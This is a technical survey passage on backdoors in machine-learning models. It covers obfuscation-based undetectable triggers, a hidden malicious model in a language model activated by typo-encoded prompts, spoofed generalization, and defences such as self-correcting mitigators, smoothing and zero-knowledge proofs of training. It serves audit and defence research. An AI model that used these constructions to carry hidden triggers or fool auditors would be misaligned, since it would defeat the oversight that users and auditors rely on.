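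Researchers have broken some of the proposed constructions of iO, as *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021) recounts. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction that is secure if four well-studied problems are hard, even for attacks that take somewhat more than polynomial time. The first is LWE. The second is a relative of LWE in which most equations are exactly right and a few are arbitrarily wrong. The third is breaking a local pseudorandom generator, similar to the ones Daniely and Vardi use. The fourth is a problem about elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could solve, which would break the construction even if LWE stayed hard. The signature and cosine backdoors need fewer assumptions.

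The definition of iO allows any polynomial increase in a program's size and running time, which can be enormous. A network with a million 32-bit weights performs about a million multiplications per input, each taking a few thousand logic gates, for a total of a few billion gates. A hypothetical obfuscator that squared this number would produce around 10¹⁹ gates and still meet the definition. Programmers who implemented earlier iO candidates in the 2010s could obfuscate only tiny functions, such as comparing an input with one fixed string. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether heuristic obfuscation, or cryptography weaker than iO, could replace it.

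### A trigger that no efficient defender can flag

With iO, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defender can reliably flag backdoor triggers in polynomial-size circuits in general.

The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, which turns a key K and an input x into a random-looking bit. Puncturing K at an input x* produces a weaker key that computes the function correctly everywhere except at x*. The bit at x* still looks like a coin toss, even to someone who has the punctured key.

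A pseudorandom generator that turns one key into two is enough to build such a function. It turns K into K₀ and K₁, then K₁ into K₁₀ and K₁₁, and so on, so that the bits of each input give a path through a tree of keys. With three-bit inputs, the function's value at 101 is the first bit of K₁₀₁. The key punctured at 101 consists of K₀, K₁₁ and K₁₀₀. Anyone holding these can compute the other seven final keys, but getting K₁₀₁ would require K₁₀ or a key above it, and nobody can run the generator backwards. For n-bit inputs, the punctured key has n parts.

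The attacker sets the input distribution to uniformly random n-bit strings. The argument compares three circuits, each of which has gone through the obfuscator:

- The honest circuit f computes the pseudorandom function with the full key K.
- The intermediate circuit contains the key punctured at x*, along with the correct answer for x*, written in separately.
- The backdoored circuit f* is the same as the intermediate one, but with the written-in answer flipped.

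The defender sees either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The first step from one case to the other replaces the fresh input with x*. The distribution of what the defender sees stays the same, because x* is also random and the attacker chose f without knowing x*. The second step replaces f with the intermediate circuit, which computes the same function. Once the attacker has padded the two to equal size, iO makes them indistinguishable, even to a defender who knows x*.

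The remaining step is to flip the written-in answer. If an efficient defender could notice the flip, anyone with the punctured key could write in 0 as the answer for x*, obfuscate the circuit and run the defender on it to find out whether 0 was correct. That would reveal the bit that puncturing hides, so no efficient defender can notice the flip. The advantages from the three steps are negligible, and so is their sum, so an efficient defender can hardly do better than a coin toss.

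The obstacle is entirely computational. A defender with unlimited time could easily flag the trigger, because the backdoored circuit differs from the honest one on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. With n = 128, the voting defence would fail with probability below 10⁻²⁵, even for circuits with trillion-bit descriptions.

The honest function's decisions in this proof look random to anyone without the key, so it isn't a plausible loan classifier. It also has to be hard to learn, because the voting defence runs the suspect function without using its code and is therefore unaffected by obfuscation. Obfuscation defeats defences that depend on seeing how the function works, like the one for decision trees.

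The proof doesn't settle the open question of whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable, because the definition of iO allows the obfuscated circuit to be much deeper than the original.

### When every honest model is obfuscated

Kalavasis and colleagues apply iO to the original audit problem, in which the auditor has the whole model but no suspicious input. They assume that the agreed training procedure ends with obfuscation. The firm trains a network in any way it likes, converts it to a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The conversion to a circuit rounds numbers to k bits, which changes the output by at most L/2ᵏ, where L is the maximum factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. With L = 100 and k = 32, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

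A dishonest firm alters the circuit just before obfuscating it. The altered circuit reads the low-order digits of the application as a seed followed by a signature. It contains a public signature key and a fixed number r, which the firm made by running a pseudorandom generator on a secret seed. If the generator turns the application's seed into r and the signature is valid for the high-order digits, the circuit gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original circuit.

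The proof needs more than a signature check. Valid signatures exist even if nobody can find them, so a circuit with the check computes a slightly different function from the honest one, and iO's guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function. The number r solves this problem. Suppose seeds have 128 bits and r has 256. If the firm had picked r at random instead of generating it from a seed, no efficient auditor could notice the difference. But at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers come from a seed, so a random r almost certainly has no seed, and no application can activate the backdoor. The altered circuit then computes the same function as the honest one, and iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

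The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. Every trigger contains the same seed, so a bank that recovers one trigger learns the seed, but making a trigger for another application still requires a new signature.

Kalavasis and colleagues thereby get a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable for any training method, as long as the trained network is then obfuscated. They extend the idea to language models by hiding a second, malicious model inside the delivered one. A secret message in the prompt, encoded for instance as a pattern of deliberate typos, activates the hidden model. This version assumes a suitable way to hide messages in text exists, and it lacks non-replicability.

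Because iO only covers programs of equal size, honest firms must also pad their circuits to the size of a backdoored one. In the language-model version, the padding must be large enough to hold a second model. A bank could therefore set a tight size limit in the contract, although a dishonest firm might make room for a backdoor by finding a smaller circuit for the honest model.

A simpler response is to refuse obfuscated models altogether. The agreed procedure then produces ordinary networks, so the theorem no longer applies, and a network built from scrambled logic gates would stand out, as a visible signature check does. A bank that asks for the weights to audit them has good reason to refuse an obfuscated model, since obfuscation makes the weights unreadable.

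If the firm wants to protect its trade secrets from everyone except the auditor, it can show the auditor the original network and the random numbers the obfuscator used. The auditor reruns the obfuscation and checks that it produces exactly the delivered model. If it does, any backdoor must already be in the original network, where iO does not hide it. So the theorem is a serious obstacle only for a bank that accepts obfuscated models and cannot find anyone whom both it and the firm trust to see the original.

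### Models that fit their training data and nothing else

Obfuscation can hide a model's poor performance on new inputs, as well as a rare trigger. Moitra and colleagues consider a firm that publishes a model along with its training data. The model labels all of that data correctly, but on new inputs it may be no better than random guessing. They call this spoofing. One of their examples is a drug company that publishes a model for choosing between two treatments. Outsiders can't easily test the model because that would require another large clinical study.

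In the strongest version of the result, the published model has a one-half chance of being perfect and is otherwise right on only half of new inputs. Both kinds of model fit the training data. If iO and a signature scheme with exactly one valid signature per message both exist, no efficient auditor who sees the code and the training data can tell which kind of model it is with more than two-thirds accuracy.

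Every valid input in the construction contains a signature, so outsiders can recognise valid inputs but can't make new ones. Suppose an auditor could distinguish two obfuscated programs that differ only on inputs containing one particular unseen signature. To find the first bit of that signature, a forger would write a program that behaves like one of the two if the bit is 1 and like the other if it is 0. The program can read the bit from its input when it runs, so the forger doesn't need to know it in advance. The forger then obfuscates this program and runs the auditor's method on it, and the result reveals the bit. Repeating this for every bit produces the whole signature, which is supposed to be impossible without the secret key.

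Some researchers have proposed formulas that bound a network's error on new data using properties of its weights, such as the product of certain matrix norms. If the cryptographic hardness assumptions hold, no efficiently computable formula of this kind can separate good models from bad ones for every network.

Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no unproven assumption. For any fixed power of n, a trainer with enough polynomial time can spoof every auditor whose running time is limited to that power, at infinitely many sizes n. For example, a model could be a table of a million bits, of which the training data reveals a thousand. The honest table comes from a computation that the auditor lacks the time to repeat, and to whom its bits look random. The spoofed table keeps the thousand revealed bits and replaces the rest with random ones.

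The proof that such tables exist has two cases, depending on whether it is easy or hard to compute the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without minus signs. If permanents are easy to compute, the trainer can work out how every short, fast program would behave and write a table that none of them can predict. If permanents are hard to compute, the trainer can use them to make the table. Unlike in the usual cryptographic results, the trainer must use more computation than the auditor, which is realistic when a large company trains the model.

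Testing on fresh data exposes both kinds of spoofing. A spoofed model has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 new labelled examples all right. A lender can collect such examples by waiting to see which loans are repaid. The spoofing results are more worrying where new examples are expensive or slow to obtain, as in the clinical study.

### Could the trainer explain the model?

In the proof of Christiano and colleagues, a defender with the full key K could flag the trigger by computing the honest answer for x* and comparing it with the circuit's output. An honest trainer could give K and the obfuscator's random numbers to the defender, who could confirm that they reproduce the delivered circuit. A trainer who delivered f* could not pass this check, because obfuscation never changes what a circuit computes. So a model that is impossible to analyse from its code alone can still be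 easy to check with an honest trainer's help.

Such help may not always exist. A trigger is itself a short proof that a model has a trigger, but there may be no short proof that a model has none. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. If every circuit without a trigger had a short proof of that fact, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

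The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did their work, has proposed that something weaker than proof might always be available. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

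The Center makes this precise with reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. A circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and in a random circuit each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. If the outputs were independent, P would hold with probability about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

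The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and which meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The weaker version lets V accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it accepts few random circuits. The advice only has to point out some structure that makes P plausible. The conjecture is based on Gowers's intuition that a property this unlikely must have a cause in the circuit's structure, and that the cause can be described briefly. Obfuscation doesn't obviously refute it, because the advice for an obfuscated circuit could consist of the original circuit, the obfuscator's random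 numbers and an explanation of the original.

Even if the conjecture is true, V might not protect a bank from a dishonest firm. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and scramble the rest. By the same kind of estimate, about 37% of these circuits have property P, but the Center expects that V would have to accept all of them once the advice identifies the untouched bits. Wrongly accepting the other 63% is consistent with the conjecture, because circuits of this kind are a tiny fraction of random ones. A dishonest firm, however, doesn't choose its circuit at random and could deliver one of that 63%. The conjecture is also only that advice exists, not that anyone can find it efficiently.

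*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) leans towards the view that the conjecture is false, but shows why disproving it would be hard. If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true, so disproving it would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. Under an extra assumption about how problems convert into one another, the post also shows that the conjecture implies a version with any percentage below 100, though checking time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The Center expects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

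*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) takes a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. A property can only be a surprising coincidence if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Ordinary ReLUs don't meet this condition, and a ReLU network's outputs on different inputs become more alike as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.40 from each ReLU's output brings the average to zero, and by their formula, small correlations then shrink by about 27% per layer.

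Dunbar and Aaronson conjecture that a verifier like V exists for random networks with n inputs and n outputs that use tanh, an activation function that already averages zero. The property is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As stated, the property doesn't seem rare enough. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property, and V could not reject 99% of random networks. Checking only half of the output numbers would make the property extremely rare and fix the statement. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but they argue that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

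The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a programme to estimate properties of a network's outputs from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's researchers can now do this for the average output of simple layered networks, with accuracy measured as an average over random weights. A deliberately altered network is harder because its weights aren't typical.

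According to the same overview, analysing a finished network is hopeless in the worst case if someone can obfuscate its weights. The Center therefore plans to monitor training, record structure as it appears in the weights, and use that record as advice. The overview's author acknowledges that the Center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

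## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Obfuscation can hide how a model works without changing its answers, so the model's user can still apply a defence that relies only on those answers. Some of these defences cancel a backdoor's effect without revealing whether the model had one.

### Programs that correct themselves

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo one million, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find 700,000 + 450,000 without relying on the program's answer to that one input, a user picks a random number, say 200,000, and has the program compute 700,000 + 200,000 = 900,000 and 450,000 − 200,000 = 250,000. The user then has the program add the two results, which cancels out the random number and gives 150,000 after wrapping around. All three answers are right with probability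 0.85³, or about 61%, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong about 1% of the time after 101 repetitions, and about once in ten million after 501.

This works because the errors are scattered at random. A malicious programmer could instead make the program fail whenever the first number is 700,000. Only one addition in a million would then be wrong, but the correction would always fail because it begins by adding something to 700,000.

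Some functions allow a safer rule. Suppose the program is meant to compute f(x), a fixed secret number times x, modulo one million. Then f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u), modulo one million, for any u. The user can choose u at random, run the program on u and x − u, and add the two answers without the program. Each of those inputs is equally likely to be any number modulo one million, whatever x is. So if the program errs on 15% of inputs, both answers are right at least 70% of the time, even if an attacker chose which inputs fail. If the user repeats this 101 times, with a new random u each time, the majority answer is wrong at most about once in 75,000.

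A defence against backdoors needs each query, on its own, to look like a random input. A dishonest firm can then corrupt the answers only by making the model wrong on a large share of all inputs, which an accuracy test would reveal.

Researchers usually have to find such rules by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that discovers them automatically, including for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a common component of neural networks. The sigmoid has such a rule because the ratio σ/(1 − σ) equals eˣ, so dividing its value at x + r by its value at r gives its value at x. But correcting a faulty sigmoid doesn't remove a backdoor from the weights. Removing the backdoor requires a rule for the model's whole task.

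### What counts as a clean model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to backdoored models. The paper credits Or Zamir, who helped define undetectable backdoors, with comparing this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They define a backdoor very broadly, as a malicious choice among accurate models. Many different functions would pass the bank's accuracy test, and a dishonest firm picks one that also does what it wants on particular applications. The defence takes this choice away from the firm. The bank runs a procedure called a mitigator, which can query the delivered model f and may also draw labelled examples from the population the bank serves. The mitigator is secure if, for each population, there is a fixed distribution of clean models such that every sufficiently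 accurate f leads to the same result:

- The mitigator's output follows the clean distribution, up to a negligible total variation distance.
- The output is accurate, except with negligible probability.

The clean distribution can depend on the population but not on f. The bank therefore ends up with essentially the same model as if the firm had been honest, whatever accurate model the firm delivers. A customer who bought a trigger is at most negligibly more likely to get a loan than if the firm had never planted a backdoor. The clean model can still make mistakes, but the firm can't choose which inputs it gets wrong.

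For models that output a numerical score, the researchers also use a weaker definition, which requires each score to be within distance δ of the clean model's score, except with negligible probability.

A global mitigator produces a complete clean model. A local mitigator takes one application and returns only the clean model's answer for it, which can require much less work. Either kind is worth using only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model on the bank's own data.

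The mitigator only works if f is accurate, but the bank can check this with a modest number of labelled examples. The mitigator also needs the true labels to follow a suitable pattern, and the bank may have to assume this. This is the only security assumption, and it concerns the data. The firm controls the model but not who applies for loans or who repays them. A bank that gets its labelled examples from the same firm loses this protection.

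The voting defence of Christiano and colleagues works only for random triggers. Here the attacker can choose any input, including one that contains a valid signature, but cannot influence the data distribution.

### Keeping the firm's hints and discarding its model

The global mitigator is for yes-or-no questions. Suppose an application consists of 128 such questions, with answers written as +1 or −1, and every combination of answers is equally likely. A parity is the product of some chosen subset of the answers. Any function of the answers is a weighted sum of parities, and the weight of a parity is the average of the function times that parity. For example, a rule that approves applicants with at least two favourable answers to three particular questions is

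½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every parity in its sum has a weight whose absolute value is at least τ. Here τ is ½. For any rule that depends on only seven of the questions, τ is at least 1/64.

The mitigator uses the delivered model only to find out which parities matter. The 2¹²⁸ parities are too many to check one by one, so the Goldreich–Levin algorithm searches them in groups. It first splits them into those that include the first question and those that don't. It estimates each group's total squared weight by querying the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the answer to that question. It then discards groups with too little weight, splits the rest by the second question, and so on. The squared weights of a yes-or-no classifier add up to 1, so only a few groups can have enough weight to be kept in each round. With τ = ½, the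 final list has at most 16 parities.

A backdoor can't change this list if the model is accurate enough. Suppose a heavy rule and the delivered model each differ from the true labels on at most a fraction ε of applications. They then disagree with each other on at most a fraction 2ε. Outputs are +1 or −1, so each disagreement is a difference of 2, and no parity's weight can differ between the rule and the model by more than 4ε. If 4ε is at most τ/3, every parity in the rule has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and every other parity has at most τ/3. The algorithm can tell these apart, so it returns the same list for every model this accurate.

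The mitigator now discards the firm's model and estimates the weight of each listed parity from fresh labelled examples. In the three-question example, it gets four weights close to ½ or −½. A classifier built from these weighted parities cannot contain a signature check.

By this count, the model may err on up to τ/12 of applications, which is about 4% for the three-question rule. The published theorem has a stricter limit of (τ/12)², or about 0.17%, because its proof uses squared errors so that it also covers numerical labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that numerical labels need a limit of this kind because, if the permitted squared error reached τ², a firm could leave out an entire parity and the mitigator wouldn't find it.

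For rules that depend on about log n of n questions, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules from random examples. If seven of 128 questions are relevant, a search through every possible set of seven would have to consider about 95 billion sets. The mitigator avoids this search because it can query pairs of applications that differ in a single answer, which a random sample would almost never contain.

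### Reading a score from points on a line

The local mitigators work on numerical scores. Suppose the true score is close to a weighted sum of the application's n fields plus a constant, and the applications are spread uniformly over a convex region of n-dimensional space, such as a ball. The bank wants the clean score for an application x*, which may contain a trigger.

The earlier rule, f(x*) = f(u) + f(x* − u), doesn't work here. The region doesn't wrap around, so x* − u may lie outside it. Even when x* − u lies inside, its distribution depends on x*, so a firm could corrupt the outputs at the points where it is likely to land.

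Instead, the mitigator picks a random point x in the region and draws a straight line from x* through x to the boundary. It picks a second point x′ on that line and queries the model at x and x′. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a line, so these two scores determine the score at x*.

For this to be secure, x′ must also be uniformly distributed over the region on its own. Picking it uniformly along the line would not achieve this, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its boundary. A 100-dimensional ball, for example, has only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its volume within half its radius of the centre. If x* were at the centre, uniform picks would land in that inner ball half the time, and a firm could corrupt the model there without affecting its measured accuracy. The mitigator therefore makes the probability density at distance r from x* proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, which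 puts most picks near the far end of the line.

This amplifies errors in the scores, because both points are usually far from x* and close to each other. Suppose they are at distances 0.98 and 0.99, where the model gives scores of 0.500 and 0.503. The line through these scores gives 0.206 at x*. If the second score were 0.504, the line would give 0.108, so an error of 0.001 grows by a factor of 98. In general, errors grow by a factor of about n. For a score within δ of the clean one, the theorem requires the delivered model to be within δ/(20n) of the labels on at least 99% of applications, and the labels to be equally close to a weighted sum.

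The mitigator repeats this for many pairs of points and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't matter. With 6,400 pairs, the chance of failure is provably below one in 100 million. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of fields, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples beyond those used to check accuracy. Learning a weighted sum from scratch takes about as many labelled examples as there are fields. For a bank with 100 fields and plenty of repayment records, fitting a new model would therefore be simpler than making 12,800 queries per application. The mitigator is more useful where labels are scarce.

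The firm can still move the score anywhere within the margin δ, which matters for an applicant close to the cut-off. One remedy is to round scores to a grid with a random offset. If the grid spacing is 100δ, the firm can affect the rounded score at most about 1% of the time, but rounding can add an error of up to 100δ.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give an improved mitigator for data whose noise is random and symmetric. It compares the model with fresh labelled examples to estimate how far the firm has shifted the scores, then subtracts the shift. The firm can then make a score more variable, but can't raise or lower its average. With the constants in the proof, the bound on the chance of failure stays above 100%, and is therefore uninformative, until the bank has around 10¹⁷ labelled examples.

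The method extends to polynomials of degree d, such as scores that include products of two fields. A polynomial restricted to a line has one variable and d + 1 coefficients, so the mitigator queries d + 1 points on the line instead of two. It still needs no labelled examples to compute a score, whereas the number needed to learn such a polynomial grows like a power of n, the number of fields, with an exponent proportional to d. But errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)ᵈ, which is about four billion for 100 fields and degree 2. For a final error of 0.1, the model would have to match the labels to within about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on nearly all applications, which few models trained on real data could do.

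Much of this loss is unavoidable if the bank wants the true polynomial's value. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the polynomial 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre, is below 0.1 on 99.5% of the volume but equals 1 at the centre. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore nearly right almost everywhere, whether the true function is this polynomial or zero. The bank can't tell by querying the model whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

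### Why the data must have structure

A mitigator that worked for every possible data distribution would need about as many resources as training a new model. If the firm is honest and its model gives exactly the true labels, a mitigator is a learning algorithm that can query the label of any input. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that such queries give no substantial advantage to a learner that has to work for every distribution. A learner with only random examples can collect a large sample, treat it as the whole population, and answer the queries by looking up labels in that sample.

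In the extreme case where a separate coin toss decides each label, a query reveals the label of one input and nothing about any other. A mitigator that uses k examples and q queries then does no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) examples.

Queries do help when the inputs are uniform and the labels have structure. For example, cryptographers commonly assume that nobody can efficiently learn a parity from random examples with noisy labels, a problem equivalent to LWE with every number restricted to 0 or 1. With queries, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the parity efficiently.

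All the mitigators above need uniform inputs, but real loan applications aren't uniform, because income, age and address are related. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They leave open whether broader kinds of real-world data have suitable structure, and whether a mitigator could do better by reading the weights.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

In their 2022 work on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues had already analysed randomised smoothing, a defence that assumes much less about the data. It averages the model's scores over many copies of an input, each with random noise added. Other researchers use it to certify that small changes to an input can't alter a decision.

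Suppose the scores lie between −1 and 1, and the noise in each field follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed scores of two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most about 3.84r/σ. This holds for any model, however maliciously it was built, because the distributions of noisy copies around the two inputs overlap, and the model gives a copy in the overlap the same score whichever input it came from. Calculating the overlap directly gives a tighter bound of about 0.8r/σ.

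For example, suppose a trigger changes 513 of the values in a colour image by 1/255 each, where values range from 0 to 1. The altered image is at distance 0.09 from the original. To keep the two images' smoothed scores within 0.25 of each other, the bank needs σ of about 0.28, more than a quarter of each value's range. About 1,000 noisy copies are enough to estimate a smoothed score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, regardless of the image's size.

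Noise on this scale may also ruin the model's ordinary performance. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the theorem shows that the average error increases by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of fields. In the image example, this is about 217L, so the bound is useful only if the true score changes very slowly. The bank can instead measure the smoothed model's accuracy on labelled examples.

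The bank needs to know how large a trigger can be. If the firm knows σ, the standard deviation of the noise, it can design triggers that change the input by much more than the noise does. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code would let a signature survive the noise. The bank can raise σ in response, but this eventually makes the model useless.

Smoothing also fails against a firm that wants to favour a particular customer, because the firm can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near that customer's application. Suppose applications are uniform over a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, and the model approves everything within distance 0.5 of the favoured customer's. This affects at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of applications, so no accuracy test would detect it. With σ = 0.03, the noisy copies are about 0.3 away from the original, so nearly all of them fall inside the corrupted region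 and averaging their scores still gives an approval. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that nearby inputs get similar scores, not that those scores are right. The linear mitigator avoids this by querying points spread over the whole population.

### Fine-tuning, filters and language models

Further training on clean data gives no general guarantee either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a firm can convert any network into one that computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A bank can't always rely on an external filter either. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under a cryptographic assumption that, for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

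If an attacker planted a language model's backdoor through the labels of its training data, a bank with enough known triggers can relearn the trigger rule, as Kaneko showed, and use it to block new triggers. The result also covers poisoned preference data, such as rankings of a model's answers, if that data can be computed efficiently from labelled trigger examples. It tolerates some mislabelled examples, though the bound on the number of examples needed rises by a factor of about 2.8 if 20% of the labels are wrong. Self-correction, by contrast, requires no known triggers.

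## How a zero-knowledge proof of training works and what it costs

The defences so far act on the finished model. The bank can also avoid the certifier inequality by requiring a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training procedure. Hardness assumptions then help the auditor, because a dishonest firm would have to break the cryptography to cheat.

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define exactly what the firm has to prove. The auditor sees two commitments, one to a model M and one to a dataset D. The firm must show that it can open both and that M = Train(D), where Train is a public procedure. A proof system for this statement should have four properties:

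- Completeness: a firm that really trained M on D can produce a proof that the auditor accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no efficient firm can get a proof accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns nothing about M or D except that the statement is true.
- Succinctness: the proof is short, and checking it takes much less work than the training did.

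Soundness needs a stronger form here, which requires the firm to know a suitable dataset, not just that one exist. A hash maps a large dataset to a short value, so many datasets share each value, even though nobody can find two that do. One of those datasets might happen to produce a tampered model, which would make the statement technically true.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of zero knowledge. An efficient simulator that knows none of the secrets must be able to produce fake proof transcripts that nobody can efficiently tell from real ones. An auditor therefore can't learn anything useful from a real transcript that they couldn't have learned from a fake one.

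Zero knowledge and succinctness are separate properties, though Allen and colleagues note that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely succinct. A bank that receives the weights needs a proof that hides only the data. If it also has the data, the proof only needs to be succinct. Neither property keeps the training procedure secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the auditor's checking algorithm contains the procedure, which is often a trade secret.

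### Turning a gradient step into algebra

Each step of gradient descent computes the model's scores for a batch of examples, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Most of this work is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W, and the backward pass multiplies the transpose of X by an error signal to get the gradient for W.

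The firm commits to the data and to the weights before and after the step. It must also convert every real number into a finite field element, here a whole number modulo a prime p. With a scale of 100, 0.25 becomes 25, 0.37 becomes 37 and −0.03 becomes p − 3. The product 25 × 37 = 925 has a scale of 10,000, so the firm divides by 100 and drops the remainder. It proves the division by supplying the quotient 9 and the remainder 25, since 925 = 9 × 100 + 25.

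That equation is not enough, because the arithmetic wraps around at p. If p = 10,007, a quotient of 109 and a remainder of 32 also satisfy it, because 109 × 100 + 32 = 10,932, which is 925 more than p. A dishonest firm could then claim that 0.25 × 0.37 is 1.09. The auditor prevents this by requiring a proof that the quotient is at most p/100. Melissaris and colleagues report that earlier proofs of training and inference had soundness gaps, and they add range checks for every intermediate value the firm commits to.

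### A sum-check by hand

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets an auditor verify such a sum without adding up the terms.

Suppose an application has the four field values 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the model's weights are 2, 5, 1 and 4. The firm claims that the score is 3×2 + 1×5 + 4×1 + 2×4 = 23. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so −22, for example, equals 79. Two bits (x, y) label the four positions, in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. The polynomials A(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y and B(x, y) = 2 − x + 3y give the field values and the weights at those positions. So the firm claims that the values of A × B at the four positions add up to 23.

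1. The firm adds A × B for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, g₁(x) = 11 + 3x − 2x². The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 11 + 12 = 23.
2. The auditor picks a random value for x, say 3, and computes g₁(3) = 2. The firm must now show that A(3, y) × B(3, y) adds up to 2 over y = 0 and y = 1.
3. The firm sends g₂(y) = −6 + 20y − 6y². The auditor checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −6 + 8 = 2.
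4. The auditor picks a random value for y, say 4, and computes g₂(4) = −22. The firm opens its commitments at this one point, showing that A(3, 4) = −2 and B(3, 4) = 11. Their product is −22, so the auditor accepts.

Now suppose the firm claims a score of 24. The true g₁ adds up to 23, so the firm has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most 2 of the 101 possible values of x, so the auditor's random choice almost always leaves the firm with another false claim to defend. Over both rounds, the firm escapes detection with probability at most 4/101, or about 4%. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general bound as the number of rounds times the degree, divided by the size of the field. Liao and colleagues use a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements. For a sum of 4,096 terms, which takes 12 rounds, the bound is below one in 10⁷⁵.

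One sum-check can verify a whole matrix product, because the auditor can test a random combination of all the entries. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the firm's extra work for the proof grows only with the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix.

The messages in this example leak information, since g₁(0) = 11 is the sum of the first two products. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, a 2023 survey, explains that the firm can prevent such leaks by hiding the polynomials with commitments. The firm can also replace the auditor's random choices with a hash of everything it has sent so far. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later.

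### Tables for the rest, and one proof for many steps

Functions such as ReLU and the exponentials inside language models are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. The firm and the auditor instead agree on a table that pairs every permitted input with its output, and the firm proves that each pair it used is in the table. Suppose each pair is encoded as one number, the table contains 1, 4 and 7, and the firm used 4, 7 and 4. The firm commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs (0, 2 and 1 times). The auditor then picks a random β, and the firm proves that

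1/(β+4) + 1/(β+7) + 1/(β+4) = 0/(β+1) + 2/(β+4) + 1/(β+7).

If the firm had used a 5, the left side would include 1/(β+5), and the two sides could be equal for only a few values of β.

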